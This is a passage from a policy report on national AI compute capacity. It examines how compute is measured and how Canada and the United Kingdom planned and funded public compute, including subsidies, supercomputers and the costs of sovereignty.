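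The second level has legal consequences because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American police and prosecutors obtain warrants for data that American companies hold, wherever the data centre is. The Irish facility would pass the blueprint's test for sovereign compute, but some of its data would also be subject to American law. The third level mostly affects future supply, since a chipmaker's government can block exports of new chips without stopping those already installed.

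Deloitte cites research from the Oxford Internet Institute that found public AI compute in 34 countries, 24 of which had chips fit for training. It also cites a finding that American and Chinese companies manage 90% of all AI compute, and it treats the remaining 10% as a share of "global capacity". That is probably a misreading, because the Oxford group counts regions and has no figures on the number of chips. The 90% is more likely a share of locations.

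The three levels are more useful to a planner than a single label of "sovereign" or "not sovereign", because each suggests a different remedy. A country with no local data centres might try to attract a foreign provider, but this would not help a country worried about foreign ownership. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on AI sovereignty, also considers whether a government could switch to another supplier, which none of the three levels covers. Moving a public service to a new cloud may mean rewriting software, transferring large amounts of data and retraining staff.

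### Estimates of quantity

The research group Epoch AI has tried to supply the missing quantities by collecting public reports on individual AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper based on this work, covered 500 systems. Lennart Heim, who had also contributed to the blueprint, was a co-author. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset and China about 15%. The largest system was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with 200,000 AI chips.

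This dataset comes closer to answering the blueprint's first question than any of the other methods, because it accounts for both the number of chips and their speed at AI work. But its authors estimated that it covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. If American companies announce their machines more often than Chinese companies do, the dataset overstates the American share. It also leaves out small clusters, which matter most to a country that is scaling out, and it goes out of date quickly, because the performance of the leading systems was doubling every nine months.

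The methods give quite different pictures of the two largest powers:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Top500 systems, November 2022 | 127 | 162 |
| Share of total Top500 speed, November 2022 | 44% | 11% |
| Cloud regions with GPUs, October 2023 | 22 | 27 |
| Cloud regions with the H100, October 2023 | 8 | 0 |
| Share of AI supercomputer performance recorded by Epoch AI, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
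| Top500 systems, June 2026 | 162 | 30 |

China led in the two earlier counts of sites or systems, and the United States led whenever researchers considered speed or chip quality. The methods also show that a few countries have most of the world's powerful machines. Because the methods miss different things, their agreement is fairly good evidence for the broad pattern. It is much weaker evidence for the exact size of the gap, especially because secrecy about Chinese machines affects both the Top500 and Epoch AI's data.

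For most other countries, the methods are too coarse to guide a budget. They can show that a country has no training chips in the public cloud, but not whether it has 500 accelerators or 5,000. They also measure only supply. There is still no comparable international data on the blueprint's second question, how much compute a country needs. The small 2022 survey is the nearest thing to evidence on demand.

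These gaps matter for the OECD.AI Index of February 2026 because the OECD had said the index could use the cloud data. OODA Loop expected the index to benchmark countries on the availability of AI compute in the public cloud. Availability is reasonable to include, but a score based on it would favour a country offering one good chip over a country with a large public supercomputer and no commercial cloud. A government should check what such a score measures before treating a low one as a reason to buy hardware.

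Governments can get better figures by requiring companies to provide them. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that Norway has made data-centre operators register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. A register that also included the number and type of accelerators would fill the largest gap in the OECD's data, at least for machines inside the country. A government would still have to ask its firms how much compute they rent abroad.

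## What governments have planned since 2023

Governments have spent money on compute without waiting for better figures. Canada and the United Kingdom make good test cases because both had begun to assess their needs before the blueprint came out. Their plans show which of the blueprint's questions governments answer and which they skip, but not whether the blueprint improves results, since nobody knows what either government would have done without it.

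### Canada through the OECD's framework

The clearest documented use of the blueprint came from outside government, in a March 2024 study for the Dais, a Toronto policy institute. *Can Canada Compute?* (Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen, 2024) assessed Canada's compute capacity, effectiveness and resilience, using published data and off-the-record talks with experts.

The study ranked Canada last in the G7 for compute capacity. *Canada's plans to bridge the AI compute gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, explains that the figures came from the Top500 list of November 2023. Canada's ten listed systems had a combined capacity of 41 petaFLOPS, compared with 82 for the United Kingdom and 3,726 for the United States. Per person, the United States had about 11 times Canada's capacity, rather than 90 times, and the United Kingdom had about a fifth more, rather than double. The study's summary gives only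 the unadjusted British figure, which makes Canada look further behind than it was relative to its population.

The count has the usual faults of the Top500. Four of the ten machines, with about half the combined speed, belonged to the federal government's shared IT agency, and only three of the five university systems had hardware suited to AI. The count also left out the data centres that American cloud companies run in Canada. Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen estimated that the listed machines together would take 100 days to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Their own figures give about 88 days, and in practice machines in different cities could not share the job.

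On effectiveness, they found that public machines mainly served researchers, in fields such as climate science and aerospace, while companies rented from American providers and limited their use because of the price. On resilience, they found that Canada had no policy specifically for access to AI compute. Only C$40 million of the C$573 million in the national AI strategy went directly to compute. The blueprint treats policy as part of effectiveness, so two analysts using the same framework could easily put the same fact under different headings.

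Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen could not say how much compute Canadian firms needed. They warned that the government might pay for capacity that nobody used, and said it should understand demand before buying in bulk. Even so, they suggested buying cloud services worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They also estimated that a domestic expansion of 123 petaFLOPS would cost upwards of C$400 million. They chose that size to bring Canada level with other countries rather than to meet an estimated need. Other governments may well rely on such comparisons too, because a ranking is much easier to find than a forecast of demand.

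### A budget first, then a consultation

In April 2024, a month after the study, the federal government promised C$2 billion for compute over five years. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry department, held its consultation from June to September. The blueprint has governments assess needs before they decide what to spend. Because ISED consulted people after the government had announced the total, their answers could affect how it divided the money but were unlikely to change the amount.

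ISED's *What We Heard Report* (2024) summarises round tables and more than 1,000 written submissions. High cost was a barrier for 45% of AI firms and developers but for 25% of researchers, who more often named availability (43%). Much of the difference arises because Canadian researchers use the public machines for free. Free access also makes their waiting times a poor measure of how many more machines they need.

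Like the OECD's survey of 118 people, the consultation did not use a random sample, and its percentages don't show how much more compute anyone needed. But it was more useful to planners because it distinguished firms, which wanted lower bills, from researchers, who wanted more machines. Participants also warned that advanced hardware would be underused without trained support staff.

The strategy that followed in December 2024 fits this division fairly well. ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* has three parts:

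- The AI Compute Challenge offers up to C$700 million for commercial AI data centres.
- Public supercomputing receives up to C$1 billion. ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, divides this into C$705 million for a large national machine, C$95 million for a secure facility and C$200 million for near-term investments, largely in existing systems.
- The AI Compute Access Fund offers up to C$300 million towards the computing bills of Canadian businesses.

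Measured against the blueprint, Canada's strategy is strongest on access. It also does reasonably well on skills, since ISED's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* pairs the national supercomputer with a service to train and support its users. On resilience, ISED focuses on sovereignty, requiring the supercomputer to be in Canada and under Canadian control.

### Canada in 2026

Progress on the supercomputer has been slow. ISED now offers about C$890 million over seven years to build and run it, and was still taking applications in June 2026, more than two years after the budget. It told applicants that it intended to choose a single lead organisation and notify that organisation in the fall.

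The subsidies reached users sooner. By late November 2026 the government had committed more than C$118 million from the Access Fund to 89 companies, according to *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Riehl, 2026), a report for the technology news site BetaKit. By then the government had also added C$700 million to the fund, bringing it to C$1 billion, because demand had far exceeded the original sum. That demand is evidence that firms want subsidised compute, but weaker evidence of how much they would buy at full price.

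In June 2026, ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* estimated that commercial users would require 5.5 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. Canada has about 0.3 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity, according to a Boston Consulting Group report cited by Scott (2026) in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*. To meet that demand, supply would have to grow about eighteenfold in four years. ISED was negotiating partnerships for a proposed 0.85 gigawatts by 2030, about 15% of the estimate, and expected large foreign cloud companies to supply much of the rest.

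This estimate is a better attempt at the blueprint's second question than most countries have made, but it is a weak basis for a budget. ISED concedes that estimates vary and doesn't explain how it arrived at this one. The estimate is also in gigawatts, which measure electrical power, and a newer chip can do far more calculation with the same power. Sean Mullin, a former adviser to the prime minister who helped design the compute strategy, told BetaKit that current building plans assume a huge increase in demand.

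In the 2024 consultation, industry generally told ISED that price was a bigger problem than access. By November 2026, capacity was scarce enough that data-centre builders could choose their customers, and they tended to prefer established foreign firms to Canadian start-ups. "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab told BetaKit. The federal budget that month promised to help Canadian AI companies obtain 500 megawatts through financial guarantees and advance purchase agreements. A plan based on the 2024 answers would have spent too much on discounts and too little on new supply.

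That is a good argument for the monitoring that the blueprint recommends. Canada's 2025 budget proposed C$4.5 million a year, drawn from existing resources, for Statistics Canada to measure AI and technology. That is about 1% of the compute strategy's average annual budget, and it has to cover much more than compute. MacMillan complains in a self-published newsletter essay, *Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, that the strategy has no measurable criteria for success. The subsidy figures, for example, record how many firms received money, but a government also needs to know what the money allowed those firms to do that they couldn't do before.

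### The United Kingdom's stop and start

The British government's *Future of Compute Review* came out on 6 March 2023, six days after the blueprint. An independent panel led by the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani found that the United Kingdom had 1.3% of the world's supercomputing capacity and had fallen from third place in 2005 to tenth. The panel called for an exascale machine and at least 3,000 accelerators for AI researchers. The review also dealt with skills and access, so it covered many of the same topics as the blueprint.

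The UK government chose Edinburgh for the exascale machine in October 2023. In August 2024, a new government withdrew the £800 million planned for it, along with £500 million for AI research computing, saying its predecessors had never set the money aside. It reversed course in June 2025 and promised up to £750 million for a national supercomputer at Edinburgh. The blueprint's advice on monitoring covers ageing hardware and upgrades, but the Edinburgh project lost its funding after a change of government, despite a careful assessment of need.

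The *UK Compute Roadmap* of July 2025 set a target of expanding the public AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, and forecast that the country would need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data-centre capacity by then. Canada's forecast is only slightly lower, although the United Kingdom has about 1.7 times as many people. Canada may expect its cheap, clean electricity to attract more computing, or the two governments may be counting different things. Either way, scaling one of these forecasts to another country's population would not give a reliable estimate of that country's needs.

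### A surge of projects on American technology

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed projects meant to make countries more self-reliant in AI. Its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counted 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, models made up 32% of projects and data 9%, which leaves about 59% for infrastructure. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

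These are counts of projects, so a small cluster can add as much to the total as a national supercomputer. Projects may also be announced years before a machine is working. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes the United States and China, where much of the world's compute is. The index is good evidence that many governments now want domestic compute, but weaker evidence that they have obtained it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still finds large-scale compute concentrated in a small number of countries.

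A domestic machine also does not end dependence on foreign suppliers. CNAS (2026) pointed out in February that many such projects still rely on advanced chips, leading models and cloud infrastructure that are American or under American control, even where local companies build and run the facilities.

Public budgets are also much smaller than private ones. Fortune reported in "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree" (October 2026) that Amazon planned about US$220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to US$205 billion and Microsoft about US$170 billion. Together that is about US$1.6 billion a day, which is worth more than the C$2 billion Canada originally budgeted for five years.

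The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the companies serve customers worldwide and Amazon also builds warehouses. Still, trying to match them looks hopeless for a country of Canada's size. Public money can do more for those the market serves badly, such as researchers who need free access or start-ups that can't sign a long contract. Canada's guarantees follow this reasoning, since they aim to attract private capital with a promise to buy.

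### Oversight and the price of sovereignty

Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and other organisations objected that the British review funded compute without governing its riskiest uses. One reply is that companies train the most capable models on their own machines, so rules for a university supercomputer would miss most of the danger. Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen argue that Canada needs more compute, or more access to it, to take a full part in governing AI.

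The first reply is fair for small research systems but becomes weaker as public support moves to large private data centres. A government that guarantees the sale of 500 megawatts is in a strong position to ask who uses it and for what. Canada's call for its national supercomputer lists five priorities: capacity, speed of delivery, room to expand, sovereignty and economic benefit. The sovereignty item uses "governance" to mean Canadian control over data and operations. Canada also funds an AI Safety Institute, with C$50 million from the 2024 budget and another C$50 million from the 2026 strategy. The simplest improvement would be to give the institute a say in the terms of use.

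Bill Whyman, in "Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum" (December 2025), makes the opposite criticism of the plans, that sovereign controls raise costs and slow growth. Canada's Access Fund shows how large the cost can be. It pays up to 50% of a firm's bill from a foreign cloud provider and, since November 2026, up to 80% of a bill from a Canadian-owned one. At the full rates, a firm pays C$500,000 itself on either a C$1 million foreign bill or a C$2.5 million Canadian one. A Canadian provider could therefore charge up to two and a half times as much as a foreign one before the customer had a financial reason to choose the foreign one. At that price, the government's share would rise from C$500,000 to C$2 million.

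Even if Canadian providers charge no more than foreign ones, the money doesn't go as far. A fund of C$1 billion supports C$2 billion of computing at the 50% rate for foreign providers, but C$1.25 billion at the 80% rate for Canadian ones. The argument for the higher rate is that the country is buying a kind of insurance. In the Brookings Institution paper *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) link the interest in sovereignty to growing dependence on a small number of firms and jurisdictions, and accept that sovereignty can benefit national security. ISED likewise wants infrastructure that a foreign government cannot restrict or withdraw.

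Using a Canadian-owned provider gives less protection than the price might suggest, because the provider probably still runs on American chips. The expense is also easier to justify for hospital records than for marketing software, but the Access Fund offers the same 80% for both. Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen warned in 2024 that full sovereignty might be unachievable and not worth the cost.

### How much of this came from the blueprint

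Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen named the OECD's framework, quoted its definitions and organised their findings around it. No comparable evidence links the blueprint to the Canadian government's decisions. ISED's overview of the strategy credits the 2024 consultation and doesn't mention the blueprint. *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026), an entry in the OECD's online catalogue of AI policies, records what Canada did but doesn't show that the OECD prompted it.

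An indirect influence is possible. The Dais study set out three options: subsidise cloud services, pool resources with allies, or build at home. Canada has since adopted versions of all three, though it announced only in October 2026 that it would join the European supercomputer programme, its version of the second (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). ISED's consultation report also repeated the claim that Canada trailed the rest of the G7. But the three options were obvious, and the ranking could have come straight from the Top500.

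The published blueprint cannot have prompted the British review, which began in 2022. British officials were co-chairing the Expert Group over the same period, so either could have influenced the other. CNAS attributes the wider surge to rapid progress in AI and anxiety about technological dependence. Infrastructure projects began to accelerate only after mid-2024, more than a year after the blueprint appeared. Most governments would probably have bought compute without the OECD's advice.
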